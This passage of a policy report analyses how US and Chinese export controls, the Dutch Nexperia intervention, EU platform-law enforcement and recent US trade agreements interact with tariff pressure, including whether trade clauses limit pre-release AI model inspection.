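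When the year ended, both sides kept their rules suspended. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the US suspension to January 10, 2027. China extended its pause to the same day, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China also suspended for another two months a ban on 16 American entities buying goods with military uses, which Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) attributed to the latest round of trade talks. China's separate pause on limits affecting gallium, germanium and antimony now runs to January 27, 2027 (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026).

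China never suspended the export licensing requirements it introduced in April 2025, which had caused the first shortages. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that they still cover dysprosium and terbium, which are used in high-performance magnets for electric cars and missiles. The United States, by contrast, gave up a rule it had only just introduced.

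The American suspension is hard to explain without Chinese pressure. Some American exporters disliked the rule, but they had no time to campaign against it, and the two governments' dates match to the day. The evidence is weaker on whether China could have forced a bigger concession. Washington announced new limits on AI chips three days before Trump and Xi met again on November 19, 2026, and Beijing expressed "strong dissatisfaction". The leaders met anyway and left their disputes over chips and export controls unresolved (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

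### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

The Dutch government came under pressure from both sides over Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips, and carmakers use hundreds of them in each vehicle. The United States had put Wingtech on its main export control list in December 2024, so the subsidiary rule would also cover Nexperia. In June 2025 American officials told Dutch officials that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive to earn an exemption. A Dutch court later published that exchange.

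On September 30, the day the subsidiary rule appeared, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to take power to block major decisions at Nexperia. The minister cited signs that the chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe, and denied acting at American request. A week later, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive in a case brought by Nexperia's managers.

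On October 4 China banned exports of finished chips from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which packages most of the company's output. Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks, and Honda cut production in North America. China began to grant exemptions in November, after the Trump–Xi meeting. On November 19 the Dutch minister suspended the order, 50 days after issuing it. Chinese pressure meets the tests for having caused the suspension, since the minister's original concerns remained. It is less clear whether American pressure caused the order. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the government's own account also fits.

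The suspension ended the government's part in the dispute but did not return control to Wingtech, because the court's measures stayed in force. By November 2026 the fight had spread to courts in both countries:

- A Chinese court froze 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) in assets belonging to Nexperia and a Dutch equipment maker, ITEC (China Daily, *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court*, 2026).
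- Nexperia sued Wingtech and three others for $2 billion, alleging that they had built a rival supply chain in China (Li 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*).
- The Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the order had no force in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

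The minister could trade the order for chips, but had no power to trade away the court's measures.

### Why the limits on AI chips keep changing

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025, the Biden administration used its last week in office to extend licensing to the whole world through the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips freely, most other countries faced caps, and China and other countries under arms embargoes remained barred. The rule also created the first US export control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Companies were to comply from May 15.

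Two days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had campaigned against it, and the European Commission had complained that it divided EU members between the first two groups. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the present rules, mentions protests from both industry and allies. But Trump had already revoked Biden's main AI order and did not need foreign complaints to drop another Biden policy. The allies had asked for this outcome, so their case passes the first two tests, but nobody can say how much their protests contributed to it.

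In April 2025 the Trump administration required a license to export Nvidia's H20 to China, a chip designed to fall just under the earlier limits. In July it said it would grant those licenses, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the decision as part of the bargain with China over rare earth magnets. He also argued that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology. Chinese leverage, company lobbying and a change of strategy all favored granting the licenses, and the order of events doesn't show how much each contributed.

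The second step allowed sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. Trump announced it in December 2025, on condition that the US government receive 25% of the proceeds. A January 2026 rule replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). Trump's decision followed the South Korean summit, but also months of lobbying by Huang, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

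China's later conduct suggests that it had not pressed hard for the H200. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, reportedly up to 100,000 chips each. Beijing required its own import licenses and let the first deliveries in only in August, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November several large companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval. Nvidia then stopped shipping. If Beijing had spent its leverage on these chips, it would probably have let more of them in. Lobbying and the argument for keeping China dependent more likely explain Washington's approval, though Reuters describes the arrangement as one the two governments negotiated.

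The United States tightened its export rules again on November 19, 2026. It now requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It also requires a license for chips going to any data center, anywhere, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed, or about 760 H200s. The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

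The rule's official purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power they can't import (Bureau of Industry and Security 2026, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*). It came as Congress was investigating chip smuggling. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, and both Republicans and Democrats raised concerns about the existing controls (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why Huang had put profits ahead of national security and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). No foreign government had asked for the new limits, which most likely resulted from pressure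 from Congress and the administration's own security concerns.

### Outcomes and causes

The suspended rules count as "left unenforced" and not as "delayed" if they had already taken effect when the government stopped applying them.

| Rule | Outcome | Most likely main cause | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment | Tightened | American pressure | November 2026 |
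| British policy on Huawei | Tightened | American sanctions, with domestic opposition | July 2020 |
| US limits on chip-design software | Repealed | Chinese rare earth controls | July 2025 |
| US subsidiary rule | Left unenforced | Chinese rare earth controls | November 2026 |
| China's rare earth controls of April 2025 | Held | | December 2026 |
| China's rare earth controls of October 2025 | Delayed for parts not yet in force, otherwise left unenforced | The truce with the United States | November 2026 |
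| Dutch order on Nexperia | Left unenforced | Chinese ban on chip exports | November 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | Mostly repealed | Change of president; effect of allies and industry unclear | November 2026 |
| US limits on the H20 | Narrowed | Cannot be determined | July 2025 |
| US limits on the H200 | Narrowed | Company lobbying and strategy | January 2026 |
| US limits on remote access and sales to five more countries | Tightened | Domestic politics and security concerns | November 2026 |

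These cases are a selection of prominent disputes, so the shares in the table don't estimate how often such pressure works.

### Why executives can trade these rules away so fast

US negotiators can credibly promise changes to most export control rules because the current law, which Congress passed in 2018, lets the executive write, suspend and withdraw them. Suspending a rule can take little time or procedure. The second suspension of the subsidiary rule took effect on November 9, 2026, four days after the Bureau of Industry and Security filed the notice. The law exempted the suspension from the usual requirements for advance notice and public comment. The bureau did not consider the comments it had already received on the original rule, and left them for future rulemaking.

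Officials can change controls even faster through licenses and letters. The US government imposed the 2025 limits on chip-design software by writing to the main suppliers, and lifted them the same way about five weeks later. Officials can also approve more license applications without changing the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Outsiders can rarely see such a change until the goods have shipped.

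The MATCH Act appeals to its supporters partly because a president could not lift a statutory limit at a summit. But a statute protects a rule only as far as it limits the executive's discretion. If it lets officials grant waivers, foreign governments can bargain over the waivers.

A government can quickly restore a rule it has suspended, which makes a suspension more useful in bargaining than a repeal. Each time the subsidiary rule is due to return, Washington can ask for something in exchange for extending the suspension. China can do the same with its October controls.

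### Why a scarce input is a stronger lever than a tariff

A tariff makes a sale more expensive, whereas a refusal to supply a part can stop production. Suppose a $30,000 car contains $100 worth of magnets that only one country makes. A 25% tariff would add $25 to the carmaker's costs. If the supplier refuses to sell the magnets, the carmaker loses a $30,000 sale and the supplier loses $100. These numbers are invented, but a shortage of Nexperia's cheap chips has stopped real assembly lines. In the bargaining condition, the cost to the target (C) is very large, and the threat is easy to believe because carrying it out costs the sender little.

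Tariffs also hurt importers in the country that imposes them. American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145% in April 2025, and China did not give way before Trump cut them in May. Trump threatened a 100% tariff that October but never imposed it. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from three meetings with Xi in 2026.

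Export controls weaken with use because the target looks for other suppliers. The United States is paying for rare earth mines and magnet factories outside China and has organized Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. China is doing the same with chips. By limiting its companies' access to the H200 chips they want, it accepts slower AI development now to depend less on American suppliers later. But new mines and chip factories take years to build, which is too late for a government whose production lines will be empty within weeks.

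Few governments that regulate AI control an input as scarce as rare earths or ASML's machines, and nearly all of them need American AI chips. The November 2026 rule gives Washington leverage over five more countries through export licenses. One of them is Brazil, which already faces a Section 301 tariff. The stated reason for the new licenses is the risk that chips will end up in China. The licenses do not depend on a country's AI laws, but officials could link the two without changing the rule.

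## Are platform laws still enforced when tariffs are threatened?

The EU has kept fining American platforms through nearly two years of tariff threats, including €890 million for Google in July 2026. But its fines under the Digital Markets Act have been a tiny fraction of the legal maximum, and the Commission reportedly delayed some decisions during trade talks. Because platform laws are statutes, ministers cannot suspend them before a summit the way they can suspend most export controls. Officials can still weaken enforcement without changing the law, by working slowly, settling cases and keeping fines low.

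### What the two EU laws require

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to "gatekeepers", the large platforms that other businesses need in order to reach customers. A gatekeeper may not rank its own services above rivals' services, and it must let app developers tell users about cheaper offers elsewhere. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers a much wider range of online services, which must explain their moderation decisions and act on illegal content when someone reports it. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks they create and give researchers access to data. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue under the DMA and up to 6% under the DSA.

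Most gatekeepers are American because few companies elsewhere reach the thresholds. A company generally qualifies if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU, and either €7.5 billion in yearly EU revenue or a market value of €75 billion. By May 2024 the Commission had named seven: Alphabet (Google's owner), Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, the Chinese company ByteDance, and Booking, which runs its hotel site from Amsterdam but has an American parent.

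### Do the laws single out American companies?

In November 2025, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told EU ministers that such thresholds often catch almost only American companies, according to Eunews (2025). He also complained of large fines and aggressive enforcement. Eurometal's *EU-US steel pact hinges on digital rules* quotes him as saying that companies sometimes feel "the goal posts are moved". The DMA's list of services also affects which companies are covered. It omits music streaming, for example, which leaves out Sweden's Spotify.

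Like defenders of digital services taxes, the EU replies that the thresholds depend on a company's size, not its nationality. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, defended the rules as "democratically adopted" in Bloomberg's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules* (2025). Some American companies also gain from the DMA, such as the game maker Epic, which wants to sell to iPhone users without paying Apple's commission.

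The American complaint of discrimination is stronger against the DMA than against the DSA, whose strictest duties also apply to the German clothing site Zalando and several Chinese marketplaces. Andreas Schwab, who steered the DMA through the European Parliament, told the Financial Times in 2021 that the law should concentrate on the five biggest American companies, and that the EU shouldn't add a European one just to please President Biden. The reason may still have been their size, since those five companies did dominate the markets that the law was meant to open. Either way, a Section 301 case does not require proof of discrimination.

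### How large were the fines, and how late?

The table includes one fine under the EU's general competition law because Washington treats that fine as part of the same campaign. The revenue shares are approximate.

| Date | Company | Law | Fine | Share of previous year's revenue | Time since the case opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Apple | DMA | €500 million | 0.15% | 13 months |
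| April 2025 | Meta | DMA | €200 million | 0.14% | 13 months |
| September 2025 | Google | General competition law | €2.95 billion | 1% | 4 years |
| December 2025 | X | DSA | €120 million | 5%, on press estimates of X's revenue | 2 years |
| July 2026 | Google | DMA | €890 million | 0.25% | 28 months |

The three DMA fines are between a fortieth and a seventieth of the maximum. In 2017 the EU fined Google €2.42 billion, about 3% of its revenue, for favoring its own shopping service in search results. Google's 2026 DMA fine covered similar conduct in several more areas, plus restrictions in its app store, but was less than a tenth as large as a share of revenue. Part of the gap arises because the older case concerned many years of conduct, while the DMA's duties had applied only since March 2024. Before the Apple and Meta decisions, the press reported that the Commission wanted modest fines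 both for this reason and to avoid provoking Trump.

X's fine was the first under the DSA and came close to the 6% limit, though X is a much smaller business. So the Commission was not lenient with every company. It was strict with X even though the company's owner, Elon Musk, had been one of Trump's closest allies.

The reported delays range from days to months:

- The Commission reportedly postponed the Apple and Meta decisions in April 2025 while Šefčovič was negotiating in Washington.
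- It planned to announce Google's €2.95 billion fine on September 1, 2025, but reportedly waited a few days because Šefčovič was worried about a promised cut in American car tariffs.
- In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Commission would not finish the X case before its summer break, as planned, because of the trade talks. The fine came in December.

The DMA case against Google may have been delayed longer. The Commission opened it on March 25, 2024, the same day as the cases against Apple and Meta, and the law sets a target of 12 months. Apple and Meta waited 13 months for a decision, while Google waited 28. The trade talks took place during those extra 15 months, but Google was also offering successive redesigns of its search page, which take time to judge. Foreign pressure passes the first two tests of cause, since the demand for softer enforcement came first and a slow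 case with a small fine partly meets it, but the third test is inconclusive.

Fines are also an incomplete measure of enforcement. Apple loosened its App Store rules after the Commission's decision against it, and Meta agreed to offer European users a choice of less personalized ads from January 2026. These changes can affect a company's income for years, whereas a fine of 0.15% of revenue would have little lasting effect on either company. If the Commission wanted to soften the DMA quietly, accepting weak compliance plans would do more than reducing fines.

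The Commission is exposed to tariff threats because it both negotiates trade deals and enforces the DMA. The trade commissioner is a member of the body that approves DMA fines. The national data protection regulators that fined Meta and Uber over data transfers are not responsible for trade deals. The Commission alone enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI, so it has the same double role there.

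### The travel bans of December 2025

On December 23, 2025, eighteen days after the X fine, the US State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. It accused them of pressing American platforms to suppress opinions. CSIS's *The New Containment Doctrine*, a paper from a Washington think tank, dates the bans to January 2026 and describes all five as officials who had helped to draft the two laws. Only one had held such an office: Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner in charge of digital rules until 2024. The other four were campaigners against online hate and disinformation:

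- Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate
- Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, who run the German group HateAid

Ahmed, a British citizen, was living in the United States, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining or deporting him.

None of the five could change an EU decision by then. The bans are more likely to affect officials who still can, and who may want to visit, study or work in the United States later. It's hard to tell whether the bans have made officials more cautious. They did not stop enforcement, since the Commission issued its largest DMA fine so far seven months later.

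### The Google fine of July 2026 and Trump's investigation

The €890 million fine was Google's first under the DMA, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*. The Commission found that Google displayed its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services more prominently than rivals' services and kept app developers from steering users to cheaper deals outside its Play store. 冯 reports that Google had 60 days to comply or face further fines, which put the deadline in late September.

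The political exchange took four days. On July 21, a group of 25 members of Congress asked Trump to open trade investigations into European technology rules (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). The Commission announced the fine on July 23 and indicated that EU digital law was not negotiable (Gaveas, 2026, *Κομισιόν*). Greer replied that Google's fines amounted to more than 2% of the EU budget, more than many member states contribute. That roughly matches the combined fines of September 2025 and July 2026, €3.84 billion, as a share of one year's budget of about €190 billion. Once a fine is final, however, the EU uses the money to reduce member states' contributions, so it does not give the Commission more to spend.

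On July 24 Trump said his post was notice of an immediate Section 301 investigation. He predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and said the penalties would be "entirely reversed", according to *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026). A Google spokesperson said the company appreciated the administration's engagement. ITIF's *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026) welcomed the announcement and treated the case as having begun.

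USTR appears not to have opened that case by early December 2026. Opening a case requires a formal notice, and Covington listed none in August. In November, USTR (2026) issued determinations against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity and proposed changes to its tariffs on Brazil, but it announced no European digital case. There is also no sign that the Commission has reversed any of the fines, although Apple and Meta challenged theirs in court.

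Trump had made a similar threat on September 5, 2025, when he threatened a Section 301 case over the earlier Google fine, as Fortnam (2025) reported in *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*. That December, USTR threatened to use "every tool at its disposal" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). None of the three threats had led to a digital case against the EU by December 2026. In the bargaining condition, each unfulfilled threat should lower p, the chance Europeans assign to the next one being carried out. Washington may prefer to keep the case in reserve, however, since it has other grounds for tariffs on the EU and an investigation would end Greer's talks with the Commission.

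### The steel tariff as the price of enforcement

The United States already charges a 50% tariff on European steel and aluminum. On November 24, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick offered a deal on these tariffs if the EU rolled back its technology rules. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, answered the same day that "the European digital rulebook is not up for negotiation" (Bloomberg, *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs*, 2025).

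The offer draws on ambiguous wording in the 2025 trade deal, in which both sides promised to "address unjustified digital trade barriers". The Commission says this does not cover the EU's digital regulations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-EU Tariffs and Trade Framework Agreement*. The law firm Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations* adds that the EU considers linking steel to digital rules a breach of the deal.

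By April 2026 the EU had softened its tone. Šefčovič told Euronews (2026) that the EU could give nothing on its legislation but was "ready to talk", and proposed a "digital dialogue". Such a dialogue could cover enforcement without any change in the law. The American demand has since become more specific. In October, Penfrat (2026), a digital rights campaigner in Brussels, quoted a POLITICO report that Washington had again warned it would not lower tariffs on steel and a range of other goods unless the EU softened its enforcement of the DMA. The Commission had passed the message on to member states.

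Holding out has been expensive for European steelmakers, whose exports to the United States fell by 30% after the tariffs, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU steel exports to US plummet 30 percent after Trump tariffs*. Like French winemakers, they now have a reason to oppose a digital rule. But the EU would gain from yielding only if Washington then cut the tariffs and kept them low, and Canada got little for dropping its digital services tax. The EU has also given the United States until the end of 2026 to act on steel and aluminum, and it can withdraw its own tariff cuts if the United States breaks its commitments, according to the European Commission's *EU-US trade deal*. On December 1, Euronews' *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026) reported that Trump was threatening new tariffs on EU goods.

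Trade may not be the main reason for European resistance. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust*, argues that the turning point was the White House's failed attempt in early 2026 to annex Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. If so, the attempt raised D, the political harm of being seen to yield, in the bargaining condition. The EU's firmness in July 2026 would then be a poor guide to how it would react to a tariff threat from a friendlier American government.

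### South Korea and Brazil

South Korea scaled back its platform regulation plans in steps. Its competition authority first wanted to designate dominant platforms in advance, as the DMA does, but gave up that approach in September 2024, before Trump's return. American business groups and Korean platforms had both objected. The later proposal, the Online Platform Fairness Act, mainly covers contracts and transparency between platforms and the merchants who sell on them. CSIS says the government chose this "fairness" framing partly to avoid a confrontation like the one over the DMA.

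In its November 2025 trade deal with the United States, South Korea promised that American companies would not face discrimination in digital services policy. ITIF (2026) welcomed the commitment but considered it insufficient. South Korea's platform bill was still a proposal in early 2026, according to CSIS. In April, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told a House committee that he hoped to see "outcomes" on digital rules from South Korea, Australia and the EU, according to The Korea Times (2026).

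American investors in Coupang petitioned USTR for a Section 301 case over how Korean authorities treated the company after a large data leak. Coupang is an online retailer incorporated in the United States that does most of its business in South Korea. USTR's *Section 301 Investigations* still listed the investors' request as a petition in May, and Covington's August survey shows no Korean digital case. South Korea's plan counts as narrowed as of early 2026. The cause cannot be determined, because Korean companies also wanted a narrower law.

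Brazil's government, by contrast, sent the Brazilian Congress a bill on competition in digital markets two months after USTR opened its investigation in July 2025. The bill would create a department to oversee "platforms with systemic relevance" and impose duties similar to the DMA's. The US House Judiciary Committee complained to Brazil's finance ministry that the bill would mainly apply to American platforms. CSIS found in early 2026 that Brazil had not withdrawn it.

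The 25% tariff that followed the investigation can be added to the forced-labor tariff, for a total of 37.5% on some Brazilian goods, whereas South Korean goods face 12.5% under the forced-labor case. The difference can't be attributed to the bill alone, because the Brazilian investigation covered many other issues and Trump was angry about the prosecution of his ally, former president Jair Bolsonaro. For the same reasons, withdrawing the bill might not have spared Brazil the tariff, which made the bill easier to keep.

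### Do large markets resist while small ones yield?

CSIS argues that the United States can extract promises from small economies but meets stiffer resistance from large ones. It cites trade agreements in which Argentina, El Salvador, Guatemala, Malaysia, Indonesia and Cambodia accepted limits on future digital regulation, though none of the agreements was in force when CSIS wrote. Its examples of resistance are the EU, Brazil and South Korea.

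Adding other disputes makes for a better test. The economic figures in this table are rough ones for 2024.

| Economy | Size ($ trillion) | Goods exports to the US, as a share of GDP | What was at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 19 | 3% | Platform laws in force | Held, with small and sometimes late fines |
| Japan | 4 | 4% | Law on smartphone app stores, due in December 2025 | Held; started on time |
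| India | 3.9 | 2% | Digital levies in force | Repealed |
| United Kingdom | 3.6 | 2% | Digital services tax in force | Held |
| Canada | 2.2 | 18% | Digital services tax, first payment not yet due | Left unenforced |
| Brazil | 2.2 | 2% | Digital markets bill | Not withdrawn by early 2026 |
| South Korea | 1.9 | 7% | Platform bill | Narrowed |
| Indonesia | 1.4 | 2% | Mostly future rules | Promised limits |
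| Argentina | 0.6 | 1% | Mostly future rules | Promised limits |
| Malaysia | 0.4 | 12% | Mostly future rules | Promised limits |
| Cambodia | 0.05 | 27% | Mostly future rules | Promised limits |

Four of the seven largest economies kept their rule or bill, and three gave ground. All of the smaller ones made promises. Size seems to help, but it wasn't enough for Canada and South Korea, which both gave ground. They sell more to the United States, relative to the size of their economies, than the other five do. Of those five, only India gave ground, and its levies may have ended for other reasons. Dependence on the American market also predicted concessions in the older Section 301 cases.

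Dependence on the American market doesn't explain why Indonesia and Argentina gave way, since both sell relatively little to the United States. They mostly gave up rules they had not yet written, so they had little to lose, and Argentina's president was an ally of Trump who had recently received American financial support. A promise about a future law is also easier to make than a repeal, and easier to go back on. CSIS counts these promises as American successes, but it also asks how Washington would enforce them.

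A large market gives a government two further advantages. American companies can't easily abandon 450 million European consumers, so they comply while they lobby. The EU can also threaten to restrict American services in return, because it buys €178 billion more in services from the United States each year than it sells there, and a 2023 EU law allows such restrictions in response to economic coercion. A country of South Korea's size that drafts an AI law has neither advantage to the same degree, and its exporters will have more to lose.

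## What limits on digital and AI rules have been written into agreements since 2025?

Ten economies have signed reciprocal trade agreements in which they promise the United States not to discriminate against its digital services and not to demand source code as a condition of doing business. The agreements don't ban AI safety rules as such, but the source code clause also covers "a particular technology" and "other proprietary knowledge", and would probably stop a regulator from demanding a copy of an American model before release. Larger partners, including the EU, South Korea and Britain, have signed only political texts on these subjects.

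### What each partner promised

The ten are Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan. CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, compares their agreements clause by clause in *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026). It treats the ten agreements as binding and the EU, Indian, South Korean and British texts as frameworks for later talks. Switzerland's joint statement of November 2025, under which Washington cut its tariff on Swiss goods from 39% to 15%, was also a statement of intent.

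The table compares four of the binding agreements with the South Korean and EU texts.

| Partner | Digital taxes | Non-discrimination | Data flows | Source code | Digital trade deals with other countries | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | None that discriminate against US companies | Yes, with a footnote on the right to regulate | Allows transfers for business, with protections | No forced access; six exceptions | Must consult Washington first | Binding 60 days after both sides give notice |
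| Cambodia | Same | Yes, plus a limit on digital competition law | Allows transfers for business | No forced access; exception for specific investigations | Must consult Washington first | Binding once both sides give notice |
| Indonesia | Same | Yes | Recognizes US data protection as adequate | No forced access; exceptions for investigations and government purchasing | Must "communicate" with Washington first | Binding 90 days after both sides give notice |
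| Argentina | Same | Yes | Recognizes US data protection as adequate | Same as Indonesia | No promise | Binding 60 days after both sides give notice |
| South Korea | No promise | Yes, including for platform rules | Will facilitate transfers | No promise | No promise | Not binding |
| EU | No promise | Will "address unjustified digital trade barriers" | No promise | No promise | No promise | Not binding |

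The duty to consult applies before a country signs a new digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests", but not before it passes a domestic law. Some partners face a harsher version, according to *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals*, a post on a trade law blog. If Guatemala, Bangladesh or Taiwan signs such an agreement, the United States may end its own agreement with that partner and bring back tariffs. The post concludes that China is the main concern. An Asian agreement on AI that included China could trigger these clauses if Washington regarded it as a digital trade agreement.

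None of the agreements was in force in early 2026, and CCIA's survey, last updated in August, still described what the clauses could do "if operationalized". Each agreement takes effect only after both governments confirm in writing that they have finished their domestic procedures. A government that regrets signing can therefore keep the agreement from taking effect by withholding its confirmation.

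*How the United States Used Tariff Deals to Weaken Tech Regulation* (Rudnitzki, Pradipta et al., 2026) reports that Indonesia began negotiating to lower the US tariff on its goods from 32% to 19%, and signed the final text on February 19, 2026. The next day, the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that the US had offered to reduce. The forced-labor tariffs of July have restored some of the pressure, though at lower rates.

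### Can a regulator inspect an American model before release?

Suppose Cambodia passes a law barring companies from offering a highly capable AI model until a regulator has tested it for two weeks, using a copy of the model's weights. If an American developer refuses and cites Article 3.4 of Cambodia's agreement, the outcome depends on three questions.

1. Is the test a "condition for doing business"? It is, because the company can't sell the model in Cambodia without it.
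2. Does the law require access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge"? The weights of an unreleased model are among the most closely guarded things a developer owns, so they almost certainly fall under this wording.
3. Does the exception apply? A regulator or court may require source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", if it protects the code from unauthorized disclosure.

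The regulator would argue that a two-week test of one named model is a specific inspection. The developer would answer that a test every model must pass is a licensing requirement, which the article forbids. The developer's reading seems stronger, since the word "specific" would otherwise add very little to the article.

A second problem for the regulator is that the ban is broad enough to cover a model's weights, but the exception mentions only source code and the algorithms expressed in it. Weights are not source code, because they are produced by training rather than written by programmers. Under a literal reading, Cambodia could order the developer to hand over its training code for an inspection but not the trained model, which a safety tester most needs.

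Cambodia could avoid most of these difficulties by testing the model through an ordinary interface, as a customer would. The developer would then provide the model's answers without handing over the model itself. This kind of testing is enough to check whether a model will help someone make a weapon, but it reveals less about hidden behavior than full access does.

Malaysia's Article 3.4 contains the same ban and the same exception for specific investigations, along with five others:

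- Companies may agree to share source code in commercial contracts.
- The government may require access to software used in critical infrastructure, as far as it needs this to keep the infrastructure working.
- It may require changes to source code so that software complies with Malaysian law, provided that the law is consistent with the agreement.
- The ban does not cover government purchasing.
- The ban does not cover measures taken for "prudential reasons".

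Malaysia's exceptions would let it inspect a model that helps run its power grid, or refuse to buy one for a ministry unless it gets full access. CCIA describes these exceptions as the most expansive of the ten. However, the "prudential" exception probably adds little for AI safety, because a footnote explains the term by referring to the soundness of financial firms and payment systems. It would help a central bank examine a lender's model. A Malaysian regulator who wants the weights of a chatbot before its release to the general public is hardly better off than a Cambodian one.

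The table applies the two articles to common AI safety duties. No court or trade panel has interpreted either article, so the entries are readings of the text.

| Duty on an American developer | Cambodia | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety policy or a summary of test results | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Let the regulator question the model before release | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
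| Disclose training methods or detailed internal tests before release | In doubt | In doubt |
| Hand over weights before release | Probably barred | Probably barred, except for critical infrastructure and government purchasing |
| Open code and weights to routine audits | In doubt | In doubt, with the same two exceptions |
| Report a serious incident | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Open source code to an inquiry after an incident | Allowed | Allowed |
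| Open weights to an inquiry after an incident | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

An inquiry after an incident is easier to defend under the clause than an audit. It is clearly a specific investigation, and the ban may not apply to it at all, because an order to explain an accident isn't naturally a condition for doing business. The clause therefore most weakens rules meant to find dangers before anyone is hurt.

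Only five of the ten clauses that CCIA prints exclude government purchasing from the ban, although CCIA writes that most of the agreements do. The five are those of Argentina, Bangladesh, Ecuador, Indonesia and Malaysia. Cambodia's clause has no such exclusion.

### Who decides what the words mean?

In practice, each government decides whether the other has broken the agreement. Under Cambodia's agreement, a side that believes the other has broken a promise should seek consultations "when practicable" and may then act under its own law. The other agreements work similarly. None of the agreements' enforcement clauses sends disputes to a neutral panel, so the United States would judge whether Cambodia's testing law broke the agreement, and Cambodia would have little to retaliate with.

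The partners didn't get secure access to the American market in exchange. Most of the agreements leave each side free to impose new tariffs over unfair trade practices, import surges, national security or "other similar reasons".

Signing a trade agreement may also make a later American tariff threat more credible by strengthening a Section 301 case. Without an agreement, USTR would have to find a neutral AI testing law "unreasonable", but under an agreement it could instead argue that the law denies the United States its rights, a separate ground on which the statute normally requires USTR to act.

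The promise not to discriminate is even vaguer than the source code clause. Burcu Kilic of CIGI, a Canadian think tank, told Rudnitzki and colleagues that it effectively prevents a country from regulating digital services at all. A law on search engines, for example, would apply almost exclusively to American companies.

That reading goes further than the text. The clause on digital taxes forbids discrimination "in law or in fact", which covers neutrally worded taxes that disadvantage American firms in practice. The clause on digital services omits those words, so a government could argue that it forbids only rules that favor other companies over American ones. A safety rule for the most capable AI models would also be easier to defend than a search engine law, because it would cover Chinese developers too. But according to the trade law post, even the tax clause leaves open whether discrimination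 depends on a rule's effect or its purpose, and whether a legitimate aim can excuse it.

### Malaysia's view of its own promises

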